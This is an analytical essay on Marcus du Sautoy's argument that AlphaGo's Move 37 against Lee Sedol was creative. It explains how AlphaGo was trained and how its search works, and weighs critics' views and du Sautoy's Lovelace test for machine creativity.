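# Marcus du Sautoy on AlphaGo's Move 37 as evidence of machine creativity

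## What du Sautoy believed about machines before March 2016

Before March 2016 the British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy thought that mathematics lay beyond the reach of computers, and the board game Go was a large part of his reason. One move in a Go game changed his mind about machines. On 10 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, was playing the second game of a match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. With the game's 37th move, now known as Move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where human teachers advised against playing so early, and it went on to win. In *The Creativity Code* (2019) du Sautoy treats the move as truly creative and writes that AlphaGo's success set off an "existential crisis" for him as a mathematician.

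In his research, du Sautoy uses tools that number theorists use to understand prime numbers to classify the possible symmetries of geometric objects. He also holds Oxford's professorship for the public understanding of science. He spent a couple of years on a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, studying the likely effects of machine learning (programming in which the computer works out its own rules from data or experience). There he encountered the ideas of Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who had long been asking whether computers could be creative, and he later used much of her vocabulary to describe Move 37.

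### The game of Go

Two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns to place a stone on an empty intersection of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones do not move afterwards, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones removes them from the board. The player who controls more territory at the end wins. (Du Sautoy awards the game to whoever has captured the most stones. That is a loose version of the rule, since a player can capture more stones and still lose.)

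Du Sautoy first saw Go as an undergraduate, when he visited the Cambridge mathematics department to see whether he might do his doctorate there. Students at the next table were slamming stones onto a board, and the mathematician John Conway explained the game to him. Conway said it was a bit like mathematics, with simple rules leading to "beautiful complexity". While watching experts play in the common room, Conway had noticed that Go endgames behaved like a new sort of number, which he named the surreal numbers. Quanta Magazine's *John Conway's Life in Games* (2015) also traces the discovery to his analysis of games such as Go. Du Sautoy bought a set when he got home to Oxford but could not identify a clear strategy for winning.

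Computers had the same trouble because a traditional game-playing program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, and Go has far more of them than chess. In chess, each side has 20 possible first moves, so there are 400 ways to play the first two moves. In Go, the first stone can go on any of 361 points and the reply on any of the remaining 360, which makes nearly 130,000 ways. The gap widens from there. Du Sautoy cites an American Go Association estimate that the number of legally possible games of Go has about 300 digits. The computer scientist Claude Shannon estimated that the number for chess has about 120.

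No computer could run through either number, so size alone does not explain why computers mastered chess first. A program has to stop searching at some point and judge who is ahead. In chess a rough judgment is easy, because the pieces have conventional values that the program can add up. The board also empties during play, which simplifies the position. Go stones are all alike, the board fills up, and a stone's worth may depend on a fight that has not started yet. Demis Hassabis (2017), in *Learning from first principles*, named both obstacles: a search space orders of magnitude larger than that of chess, and no easy way to evaluate a position. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and comes into du Sautoy's story well before the match.

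### A shield for mathematicians

Du Sautoy had for years compared creating mathematics to playing Go. Other people usually compare it to chess, and he thinks that comparison is partly fair, since a proof, like a chess game, proceeds by legal steps and comes to a definite end. But he thinks chess is a weaker comparison for how mathematicians decide which direction to take.

A strong Go player calculates but also sees patterns in the stones, often without being able to justify the move that results. Du Sautoy describes his own work similarly. He writes that step-by-step logic "won't get me very far" without a feel for what might be out there, which comes from time spent in territory already explored. His main example is the conjecture, a statement that a mathematician believes but has not proved. He says the person who makes a good conjecture often earns more respect than the person who later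 proves it. He compares the winning position in Go to the conjecture, and the moves to the steps of its proof. In a March 2019 interview with the writer Joanna Penn, he said that Go is closer to mathematics because "you're not quite sure why you make certain moves".

This comforted him. He reasoned that if a computer could not play Go, it had no chance at mathematics, which was even subtler. He called the game a "protective shield" in that interview and again in a public lecture on 29 May 2019, which the University of Oxford (2019) has published with a transcript.

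The argument's claim about computers had good evidence behind it. For decades even junior players could beat the best Go programs. Computer science lecturers taught that no machine would ever play the game well, and Hassabis heard this from his own professor at Cambridge. After computers had won at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed in the *New York Times* that Go would take another hundred years or longer, a forecast du Sautoy recalls in his chapter on the match. But this evidence concerned only the programs of the day, which could improve. The step from Go to mathematics was weaker because it rested on an analogy. Even if a computer that fails at Go must also fail at mathematics, it does not follow that one that succeeds at Go can do mathematics, so a victory at Go could at most remove a reason for feeling safe.

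### Why Deep Blue did not worry him

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. People told du Sautoy that he must be next. He notes in *The Creativity Code* that no mathematics departments closed, and he said in the University of Oxford lecture that he "never felt particularly threatened by chess".

Part of the reason, as already given, was that chess was the wrong game. Its possibilities branch in what he calls a controlled manner, so it was no great shock that a fast machine could follow them further than a person. The other part was how people wrote such programs. Deep Blue could look further ahead than any human, but human programmers had told it what to do, and du Sautoy credited them with anything clever in its play. He calls this style of programming "top-down".

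In a later interview for the Goethe-Institut's *The Machine that Unleashes Our Creativity*, du Sautoy called Deep Blue's victory "an existential crisis moment for us", which conflicts with the calmer account in his book and lecture. He also dated the victory to 1996, when Kasparov lost a game but won the match. The book and lecture agree with each other and predate the interview, so the calmer account is probably closer to the truth. But all of these are recollections from after AlphaGo, and because du Sautoy was explaining how he changed his mind, he had some reason to remember his old confidence as firmer than it was.

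Du Sautoy's account of an early meeting with Hassabis, at the start of his fifth chapter, is more convincing evidence of what he believed, because it is unflattering to him. A few years before the match, he was at an innovation conference where new companies were looking for investors. Hassabis described code that would learn, adapt and improve itself, and du Sautoy dismissed him at once. He could not see how a program might play a game better than the people who had programmed it, which seemed to him like getting more out of a machine than anyone had put in. Others were sceptical in those years too, and Hassabis had great difficulty raising money, but du Sautoy admits that he failed to recognise the idea's potential. His reaction was consistent with how he had long thought of the algorithms he used in his own work, as tools that spared him tedious sums, like grander versions of a Victorian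 calculating machine.

### Lovelace's doubt

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She was enthusiastic about it and thought it might one day compose elaborate music, but she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

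Lovelace's next sentence, as quoted in Nello Cristianini's *A different way of thinking*, is "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The British edition of *The Creativity Code* leaves out the words "know how to". The American edition includes them, judging by the passage that the mathematician Michael Harris quotes in a review for his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. The omission bears on the later argument because Lovelace limits the machine to what people know how to specify. The programmers of a learning program specify how it learns, but may not know how to specify the resulting behaviour.

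Du Sautoy sums up Lovelace's view as the belief that you cannot get more out than you put in, which he says was a mantra of computer science for many years. He had thought much the same while listening to Hassabis. So before March 2016 he believed that Go was too intuitive for a computer, and that a computer could in any case only carry out its programmer's ideas.

### The definitions he published in 2019

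Neither defence required him to define creativity. He did that in the book, published in March 2019, three years after the match. Boden's categories are older than AlphaGo, but du Sautoy chose them as his standard for judging Move 37, and proposed a test of his own, when he already knew how the game had ended.

His basic definition is that a creative thing is new, surprising and of value. The book presents this as what people who have tried to define creativity agree on; in an interview with New Humanist (2019) he credits it to Boden. Novelty is easy to produce. Du Sautoy says that he can get his computer to generate endless proposals for new symmetrical objects, most of which would interest nobody. He contrasts them with an object that he discovered himself after years of work, which he counts as his greatest moment of creativity. It surprised him and other mathematicians because it had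 an unexpected connection with number theory, and it had value because it suggested a new way into an area full of unsolved problems. In general he judges value by whether other people take up an idea and see things differently as a result. He conceded in the University of Oxford lecture that surprise and value are subjective, and he offered the definition as a useful working one, without being sure that it was the best.

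Boden's three kinds of creativity sort new ideas by what they do to the existing rules.

Exploratory creativity means finding new results while staying within the rules. Du Sautoy's mathematical example is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite collections of symmetries. Mathematicians began with four simple axioms and completed the list after 150 years without having to change them. Along the way they found the Monster, a group with more symmetries than there are atoms in the Earth. Boden believes that 97 per cent of human creativity is exploratory. Du Sautoy repeats the figure without explaining how she reached it, and it is best taken as an expert's rough estimate. He adds that computers excel at exploration because they can push a set of rules to extremes that would exhaust a person.

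Combinational creativity joins ideas from different fields. Du Sautoy points to Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the possible shapes of three-dimensional space. Perelman settled this question about shape with the mathematics of flow, using a tool called Ricci flow that smooths out the curvature of a space much as heat evens out along a metal bar. Du Sautoy's own use of prime-number methods to study symmetry is another example. He thought this kind of creativity might also suit computers, provided a programmer picked two fields worth combining.

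Transformational creativity is the rare kind, in which someone changes the rules or drops an assumption to make the impossible possible. The example is the square root of minus one. Any ordinary number multiplied by itself gives zero or a positive result, so many mathematicians held that no such root could exist, and Descartes called it "imaginary" for that reason. Yet when sixteenth-century mathematicians accepted it, the older mathematics still held. Du Sautoy wonders how a computer could arrive at the idea. In *Three Types of Creativity*, the American edition's version of the chapter, he imagines a machine whose only data are statements that squares are never negative, and asks whether it would come up with a number that breaks the pattern. He doesn't rule this out. A programmer might tell a machine to drop constraints and see what happens, though someone or something would still have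 to choose which ones were worth dropping.

Finally there is the test. Alan Turing had proposed one for machine intelligence, and du Sautoy proposed another for machine creativity, which he called the Lovelace test. Its conditions, in the British edition, are these:

- The algorithm must originate a creative work of art, meaning something new, surprising and of value.
- The process must be repeatable, so that a hardware error does not count.
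- The programmer must be unable to explain how the algorithm produced its output.
- For the machine to count as truly creative, its contribution must also be more than an expression of the creativity of the coder, or of the person who built the data set.

The phrase "work of art" doesn't fit a move in a board game well. The American wording that Harris quotes in Silicon Reckoner is broader, referring only to "something that is truly creative". The condition about explanation is also odd, because it depends on what the programmer understands. If someone later worked out how the program had reached its result, the same output would no longer pass, even though the machine had not changed.

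The condition about coders and data sets is the one that responds to Lovelace, who du Sautoy says believed it could not be met. It is also the hardest to check. AlphaGo began by learning from games between human players, so anyone who applies the test to Move 37 has to decide how much of the move was already present in those games.

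## How AlphaGo came to play Move 37 in March 2016

AlphaGo trained first on human games and then on games it played against itself. Du Sautoy prepares his readers for the self-play by describing an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games without human examples. It used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a reward. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and it was trained to raise the score.

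One of the games was Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, earning points for each brick destroyed. At first the program moved the paddle at random. Du Sautoy reports that after about 600 games it had learned to knock a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and destroyed bricks while the paddle did almost nothing. The program had not been told about this trick but found it by trial and error, and the score rewarded it.

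The Atari player relied on a neural network, which is made up of layers of adjustable numbers. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that game programmers widely thought such networks too slow and too inaccurate for games until the Atari result of 2013. Two years later DeepMind built AlphaGo by combining the same kind of learning with tree search.

### How DeepMind trained the networks

In Breakout the score changes every few seconds, but a game of Go gives no reward until someone has won, often after 150 moves or more. Learning from human games gives much quicker feedback. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo using both human games and the reward for winning. It covers the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015.

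The policy network processes a Go position much like a 19 × 19 image and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on an internet Go server. For each position, the training adjusted the network to make the human player's move more probable. On positions it had not seen, the move the network rated most probable matched the human's 57 per cent of the time, while other research groups had reached about 44 per cent. At this point the network was a model of how people play, because its training had not rewarded it for winning.

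DeepMind then copied the network and improved the copy through self-play, in which it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves the copy had chosen more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. After a day of training and more than a million games, the copy beat the human-trained original over 80 per cent of the time.

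AlphaGo's search worked better with the original human-trained network than with the stronger self-play copy. Silver and colleagues suppose that this is because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrates on a single best one. DeepMind used the copy to produce games for the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

When DeepMind trained the value network on whole human games, it memorised the results and evaluated new positions badly, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same final result. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new games and took only one position from each. The human-trained network played the first part of every game. The program then made one legal move at random, and the self-play copy played both sides from there to the end. DeepMind added the position just after the random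 move to the training set, along with the game's eventual winner.

The random move was included for variety, but it also meant the value network learned from positions no sensible player would have reached. That looks like good preparation for judging a move people hardly ever play.

The programmers still supplied some knowledge of Go. For example, the networks' input marked how many empty points each group of stones touched and whether a common capturing sequence called a ladder would work. But AlphaGo learned how to judge who was ahead through training, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had written a formula to do this for chess.

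The version that played Lee five months later was considerably stronger. Its Elo rating was 3,739, against 3,144 for the earlier version, a gap that implies about 97 wins in every 100 games. It ran on 48 of Google's own machine-learning chips, where the earlier version had used 176 graphics processors. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that its approach was similar to that of the published version, though DeepMind had improved both networks. The 2016 paper is therefore a good guide to how the program worked in March, but some exact settings may have changed.

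### How the search chose a move

During a game, AlphaGo looks ahead by running many thousands of simulations from the current position. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + u, two numbers defined below, until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
2. It evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, and a much faster and cruder move-picker plays the game out to the end. The two results count equally.
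3. It uses the combined result to update the record of every move along the path.

Q is the average result of all the simulations that have tried a move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The other number, u, is a bonus that encourages exploration:

u = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the probability that the human-trained policy network gives to the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position so far, and n is the number of those that took this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and DeepMind used c = 5 against Fan Hui.

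A move that people often play has a large P, so the search tries it early. Its bonus then shrinks as n rises, while the bonus of every neglected move slowly rises because N keeps growing. The formula never excludes a move with a P above zero, though the search may take a long time to try it. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move that it has tried most often. DeepMind preferred this to picking the move with the highest Q, because a few freak results can distort an average.

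A simplified example with only two moves illustrates this for a move like Move 37. All the numbers except c = 5 are invented. The favoured move has P = 0.3, and its simulations average Q = 0.05, a 52.5 per cent chance of winning. The unlikely move has P = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, and its Q starts at 0 because no simulation has included it yet.

After 100 simulations, all of them on the favoured move, Q + u is about 0.20 for the favoured move and 0.005 for the unlikely one. After 10,000 simulations, the values are 0.065 and 0.050. They become equal at roughly 0.062 after about 15,400 simulations, and the search then tries the unlikely move for the first time.

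Suppose this first try returns 0.10, a 55 per cent chance of winning. The unlikely move's total jumps to about 0.13, twice that of its rival, so the next simulation tries it again. Its bonus shrinks almost to nothing with more tries, but a Q of 0.10 is enough to keep it ahead. If later tries keep returning about 0.10, the move will have been tried more often than the favoured one after about 31,000 simulations in total. AlphaGo would then play a move that has a probability of one in 10,000 under its own model of human play. If the simulations found a strong reply instead, Q would drop and the search would go back to the favoured move.

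AlphaGo could easily run that many simulations. A single processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second, and the larger version that beat Fan Hui had 1,202 processors. The real search was more complicated than the example because it compared many moves at once and adjusted the policy network's probabilities before using them. The example shows how such a choice is possible, but not how long AlphaGo took to find Move 37.

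### Game two

Lee had won 18 international titles and predicted he would win the match in a landslide. He lost the first game on 9 March. AlphaGo played black in the second game, at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, and so moved first.

Go players count lines inwards from the edge of the board. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, quote a saying that there is influence on the fourth line and territory on the third, but only defeat on the second. A stone on the third line helps to secure points along the edge, while one on the fourth gives up some of that security for influence towards the centre. A stone on the fifth line, early in the game, seemed to leave the opponent too much room between it and the edge.

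On move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, said in a 2020 interview that young players learn to make them only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, the move looked wrong because it seemed to give Lee territory along the side, which a shoulder hit is supposed to limit.

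Michael Redmond, the English-language commentator and a professional of the highest rank, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he assumed someone had given him the wrong position. He later called the move creative and unique. Fan Hui, who had already lost to AlphaGo himself, also found it odd at first. He told *Wired* he had never seen a human play it, and kept repeating the word "beautiful".

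Others may have been less impressed. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a discussion thread written by Go players during the match, one player said he had heard that some Chinese professionals laughed at a move and rated it as the work of a middling professional. He wondered whether it was Move 37. This is hearsay, and the professionals may have been talking about a different move.

DeepMind's own staff were puzzled too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reprints Silver's recollection and adds a new one from Marc Lanctot, who had worked on AlphaGo and watched from the London office. Lucas Baker, who co-wrote the 2017 article with Fan Hui, was explaining the game to the room when Move 37 took him aback and he paused. He tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it, and said he would not expect to see it in a human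 game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what the program's plan might be.

Lanctot adds that he did not fully grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the public reaction, which included T-shirts. He is recalling an event he is proud of, years later, but his account is believable on the main point because he admits that DeepMind's researchers did not understand their own program.

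Lee thought for about 12 minutes before replying, according to du Sautoy, or nearly 15 according to other accounts. Each player had two hours before strict limits per move began, so Lee used at least a tenth of his time on this reply. He put a white stone directly against the black one, and AlphaGo extended towards the centre.

Play then returned to the lower left, where a long fight developed. By move 112 the fight had spread into the middle of the board, and Lee was playing only two points from the stone AlphaGo had used to follow up Move 37. AlphaGo's stones on the right could now help its stones coming from the left. Go Magic credits Move 37 with connecting distant parts of the board and supporting several weak groups at once. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

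### The one-in-10,000 figure

After the match, DeepMind's owner, Google, announced that the chance of a human playing Move 37 had been 1 in 10,000. Some retellings give the chance as 1 in 10 million, which exaggerates the move's rarity a thousandfold.

Google said only that the figure was based on its data. It presumably came from the policy network, the part of AlphaGo that estimates what people would play. If so, it is a model's prediction rather than a count of past games, which would hardly have been possible because a position 36 moves into a game of Go has probably never come up before. A network that predicts common moves well can still be far off about very rare ones. Google gave the same figure for Lee's Move 78, which turned game four in his favor, so it is probably rounded in both cases.

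The figure also doesn't measure how good the move was. The policy network would give terrible moves a low probability too, because human experts rarely play them.

### Whether the move won the game

Silver said in the 2020 interview that the stone made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board "that ended up winning the game". Two comments from the day are consistent with this. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead, and the American Go E-Journal reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo was confident of victory from the midway point, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was leading. Neither comment was specifically about this move, though, and a program can be well ahead by the middle of a game because of many moves.

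An Younggil, a professional Go player who analysed the game at the time, called Move 37 "rare and intriguing" but did not treat it as decisive. He thought that Lee's reply was exquisite and that control changed hands several times afterwards. He reserved the word "brilliant" for moves 151, 157 and 159.

Later programs give a better test of the move because they play far more strongly than any of the 2016 commentators. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a free program that learned mainly through self-play, would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This strongly supports the move's quality, though it suggests that AlphaGo's timing was slightly off.

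KataGo's main developer has since reported that the program's estimate of who is winning barely changes over Move 37 and the next few moves. This alone proves little, since the estimate before any move is already based on a good move being played. More importantly, AlphaGo had other moves that were about equally good, so it is hard to see how Move 37 could have decided the game. Lee's reply was also sound.

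The developer also found that a recent KataGo network, before doing any search, gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent, so the shoulder hit is an obvious candidate for a network trained on self-play. It seems to have been rare in 2016 more because of human habits than because finding it required deep calculation. The developer thinks calculation would not have helped much anyway, because the position contained no sharp tactics to solve. A player needed to judge whether the resulting shape would be useful 50 or 100 moves later. In AlphaGo, that judgment had to come largely from the value network and the simulated games, since its model of human play gave the move a low probability.

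Move 37 may have helped by unsettling Lee and using up his time, effects that no program measures. On the board, though, it was one very good move among many. Baker and Fan, writing for DeepMind a year after the match, likewise said that AlphaGo's greatest strength "is not any one move or sequence".

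## What The Creativity Code concluded from the move in 2019

In *The Creativity Code*, du Sautoy argues that Move 37 was creative and that AlphaGo's programmers cannot take all the credit for it. He filled out parts of the argument in talks and interviews about the book. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Something is creative if it is new, surprising and of value.
2. Move 37 was new, because strong players did not play on the fifth line so early.
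3. It surprised everyone, including commentators who took it for a mistake.
4. It proved its value by helping AlphaGo to win.
5. So Move 37 was creative.
6. Nobody wrote the move into the program by hand, and no human expert would have.
7. So the creativity was not simply the programmers' own.

Few people dispute that the move was new and surprising, but its value is harder to judge. Du Sautoy points out in the book that value in the arts can take generations to settle, as it did for Van Gogh, who sold hardly any paintings in his lifetime. Go offers a quicker measure, which is whether the move helps to win. His claim in the University of Oxford lecture that "this move won AlphaGo the game" is too strong, because AlphaGo had other moves about as good. But the argument only requires the move to be valuable, even if it wasn't decisive. KataGo's choice of the same shoulder hit is better evidence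 of that value than the result, since a player can win despite making bad moves.

Du Sautoy discussed how much credit the programmers deserved when he told the Goethe-Institut that AlphaGo's training had produced a line of code that nobody would have written and a human player would have deleted. "Line of code" is imprecise, because AlphaGo did not write code and no line in the program stood for Move 37. Training adjusted the numerical weights in its networks, and the search used the networks' outputs to choose a move. His point still holds, because a Go expert would have found no such line to delete.

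### Clever programming

Lee Sedol came to share du Sautoy's view. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that he thought the program was "merely a machine" until he saw the move and concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Computer scientists disagreed about whether AlphaGo's play was creative. In the Daily Herald's March 2016 news story *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington compared AlphaGo to the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose early moves could look foolish until the game developed. "If that's not creative, then what is?" he asked. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and author, attributed the machine's actions to the "clever programming" that had gone into it and placed the match in a long history of overhyped demonstrations.

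The programming made the move possible, as Kaplan says, but the programmers did not know the move, and it puzzled them too. By Kaplan's reasoning, a teacher would deserve the credit for whatever a pupil later discovered. Du Sautoy made a similar reply to the Goethe-Institut when he asked whether anyone credits Picasso's parents for his paintings. He added that the people who supply a program's training data do have a part in what it creates, so he claims the credit is shared.

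In *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Shi and Liu (2017) argue that AlphaGo shows no creativity of its own because the whole process runs on rules that humans set. They compare it to a program that picks two random numbers between 1 million and 100 million, multiplies them, and repeats this 361 times, once for each point on a Go board. The resulting list has probably never existed before, but nobody would call the program creative.

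The comparison shows that novelty isn't enough, which du Sautoy accepts, but it leaves out how AlphaGo chose its move in game two. The multiplying program has no basis for ranking one list above another, while AlphaGo compared possible moves by how likely they were to win and settled on one that strong players had overlooked. Liu and colleagues say they might think differently if a program gathered its own data and learned from simulated games without human help. AlphaGo partly met this condition because its value network learned from games the program had generated, though people designed the training and supplied the first games.

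Du Sautoy's argument also applies to older programs. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned through self-play, and with some opening rolls it chose a different play from the one experts favoured at the time. Later computer analysis confirmed its choice, and the play is now standard for three opening rolls. As with Move 37, nobody had programmed that choice. If Move 37 was creative for the reasons du Sautoy gives, TD-Gammon's opening play has a good claim to be creative too, more than twenty years earlier. His conclusion about AlphaGo may still be right, but machine creativity would then seem to predate the match in which he noticed it.

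### The existential crisis

Du Sautoy told his Oxford audience that he had watched the games obsessively because he realised "my life was probably under threat". Once a computer could win at Go, he could no longer tell himself that mathematics was safe. He joked to Hassabis about whether AlphaGo could become a Fellow of the Royal Society, an honour for outstanding scientists, and Hassabis answered that DeepMind was already working on it.

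In his review for Silicon Reckoner, Michael Harris finds this anxiety genuine but thinks du Sautoy has partly misdescribed it. At one point the book defines the crisis as a worry about "whether the job of being a mathematician would continue to be a human one". Harris answers that mathematics is one of the countless ways people give their lives meaning, which is not a job description. He thinks losing a source of meaning is different from losing a profession, which he sees as a political and social crisis that people should decide democratically whether to allow.

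The best reply on du Sautoy's behalf is in his chapter on the match, where he found it disheartening that Go professionals, however hard they worked, could now hope only to be second to a machine. Those professionals still had their jobs, so he was evidently worried about more than employment. Harris concedes this when he says that du Sautoy doesn't really think of mathematics as a job. Harris's objection still limits what Move 37 could threaten, because a better player can take away a champion's rank, but whether the game remains worth playing depends on why people play it.

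### The two peaks

The professionals also had something to gain, which du Sautoy explains with an analogy he credits to Hassabis. Climbers in thick fog reach a point from which every direction leads down, and they conclude that they are on the summit. When the fog clears, they see a higher mountain across the valley. They were on a local maximum, and to reach the higher peak they must first go down. In his lecture, du Sautoy compared human Go to Snowdonia and AlphaGo's way of playing to Everest. The book puts the advantage of players who use the new methods at about two stones.

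Applied to Go, the picture of two peaks means that a player who changed just one habit would do worse, and only a player who changed several together would improve. That is plausible for a stone on the fifth line, which is useful only to a player who knows what to do with it much later in the game. But the picture is a claim about whole styles of play, so one move is not enough to test it, and many games are needed. A professional might have chosen some of the other good moves available to AlphaGo, in which case the old way of playing was no worse in that position.

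M. A. Orthofer (2019), in the Complete Review, and Colin Maclennan (2020), in the British Go Journal, both wrongly describe AlphaGo as starting from scratch on its way to the higher peak. The program first learned to imitate human players, which makes its departure from their habits more impressive. People have also broken with established play without a computer, and du Sautoy recalls that Go Seigen overturned the standard openings in the 1930s. Maclennan ends by asking whether human players might learn enough from AlphaGo to reach the higher peak themselves.

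### Lee's Move 78

Du Sautoy classes Move 37 as exploratory creativity. He gives the rarer label, transformational, to a move that Lee made three days later.

Lee had lost the first three games, and with them the match. He and other professionals had noticed that AlphaGo seemed to build up its chances gradually rather than risk everything on one complicated fight, so in game four, the only game he won, he tried to force such a fight. He took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence, and planned to break into it later. By about move 70, the commentators thought AlphaGo was ahead again. Lee then thought for about half an hour and, with Move 78, put a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo answered badly, its position collapsed within a few moves, and it resigned after move 180.

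AlphaGo had reportedly given Move 78 a probability of about one in 10,000, the same as Move 37. Du Sautoy attributes the program's collapse to this low estimate, because it had barely analyzed possible replies. His explanation is consistent with AlphaGo's search method, which left improbable moves until later.

Du Sautoy treats Move 78 as transformational creativity because it broke with the usual way of playing and changed the whole game. His own definitions make this hard to defend. In *Three Types of Creativity*, a transformational act changes the rules or drops an assumption, while an exploratory one does neither. Both moves obeyed the rules of Go, so by that standard both are exploratory. If breaking a convention is enough, both are transformational, but Move 37 has the better claim because teachers warned against playing where AlphaGo played. Move 78 was an unexpected tactical move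 in a fight and overturned no comparable principle.

Google DeepMind calls Lee's move "just as unlikely and inventive" as AlphaGo's, so the odds do not separate them. The quality of Move 78 does not justify the higher label either. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond went over the game carefully and became convinced that the move "didn't actually work". AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after it. So Move 78 won because AlphaGo failed to find the answer. One Go player in the discussion *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018) thought that it deserved its nickname anyway, since players win games through their opponents' mistakes.

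The one real difference between the moves is intention. Lee had studied his opponent and deliberately changed his approach to exploit a weakness, whereas AlphaGo had no theory of Lee and chose Move 37 by the same procedure as every other move. That may be a reason to admire Lee's achievement more, but du Sautoy defines the two kinds of creativity without mentioning intention, so the moves belong in the same class by his definitions.

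### Would Move 37 pass the Lovelace test?

Du Sautoy's test requires novelty, surprise and value, but the process must also be repeatable. AlphaGo's trained networks were fixed, so the same position would produce the same probabilities each time. The search was less repeatable because it ran on many processors at once, and small differences in timing could affect which lines it explored. A rerun might have chosen a different move of about equal value. But when another program also chooses the shoulder hit, a hardware fault is not a plausible explanation for the move.

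Whether anyone could explain the move depends on what counts as an explanation. Du Sautoy told Penn that by the end of training "we actually didn't know how it was making its decisions". This is an overstatement, because DeepMind's engineers had designed the search and could read off the move's probability, its estimated value and the number of simulations that had tried it. They could say that AlphaGo chose the move because its simulations kept favouring it. But those numbers didn't give them a reason in terms of Go, such as which groups the stone would help and how. Move 37 passes the test if an explanation has to include that kind of reason. If describing the procedure is enough, the move fails, as would the output of almost any program whose makers know how it works.

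The last condition is that the machine must go beyond its coder and its data, and Move 37 meets it about as clearly as anything in the book. AlphaGo's own model of human play gave the move a probability of only one in 10,000, which supports du Sautoy's case because it shows the program was not simply copying human players. The human games still mattered, because they shaped the networks that generated its later training games, but a machine can go beyond its data without being independent of it.

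It is odd, then, that du Sautoy credits another program, the Continuator, rather than AlphaGo with passing the test. The Continuator improvises jazz using Markov chains, which choose what comes next based on what tended to follow in the music it learned from. After hearing it play in his style, the jazz pianist Bernard Lubat said, "It is years ahead of me, yet everything it plays is unquestionably me." Du Sautoy writes, in a passage that Harris quotes, that this seemed like "the moment when the Lovelace Test got passed".

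On the conditions just discussed, the Continuator looks weaker than AlphaGo. A programmer can explain a Markov chain quite easily, and Lubat's own praise suggests that much of the creativity was his. The program was good at showing a musician possibilities in his own style. In the Penn interview, du Sautoy compared Lubat's position to sitting in a small lit corner until someone turns on the lights and reveals a huge hall. The comparison describes the program's value well, but it doesn't show that the machine went beyond its data. Du Sautoy also seems to have become less enthusiastic about this kind of music. He later said in Acumen's *Cracking the creativity code* that the AI jazz improviser becomes boring after about five minutes because "it doesn't know where it is going".

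The British edition's demand for a work of art may explain why a jazz program seemed a more natural winner than a Go program.

### Machines with nothing to say

At the end of the book, du Sautoy writes that until a machine becomes conscious, it "cannot be more than a tool for extending human creativity". He compares present machines to "ventriloquist dummies" because they feel no urge to express themselves and have nothing to say beyond what people get them to do. He told New Humanist that a machine would not show creativity in the sense of expressing an inner world until it had intentions and an inner world to share.

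The Guardian's review of the book objected that requiring consciousness makes the Lovelace test pointless. The test judges a machine by what it produces, but if a machine must also be conscious to be creative, nothing it produces can settle whether it is creative. The best reply is to judge the move separately from the machine. Move 37 can be creative even if AlphaGo had no wish to make a creative move, much as a telescope can reveal a new planet without being curious about the sky. This defends du Sautoy's descriptions of the move and of AlphaGo as a tool, but not the test, which is meant to decide when a machine is "truly creative" and has no condition about consciousness.

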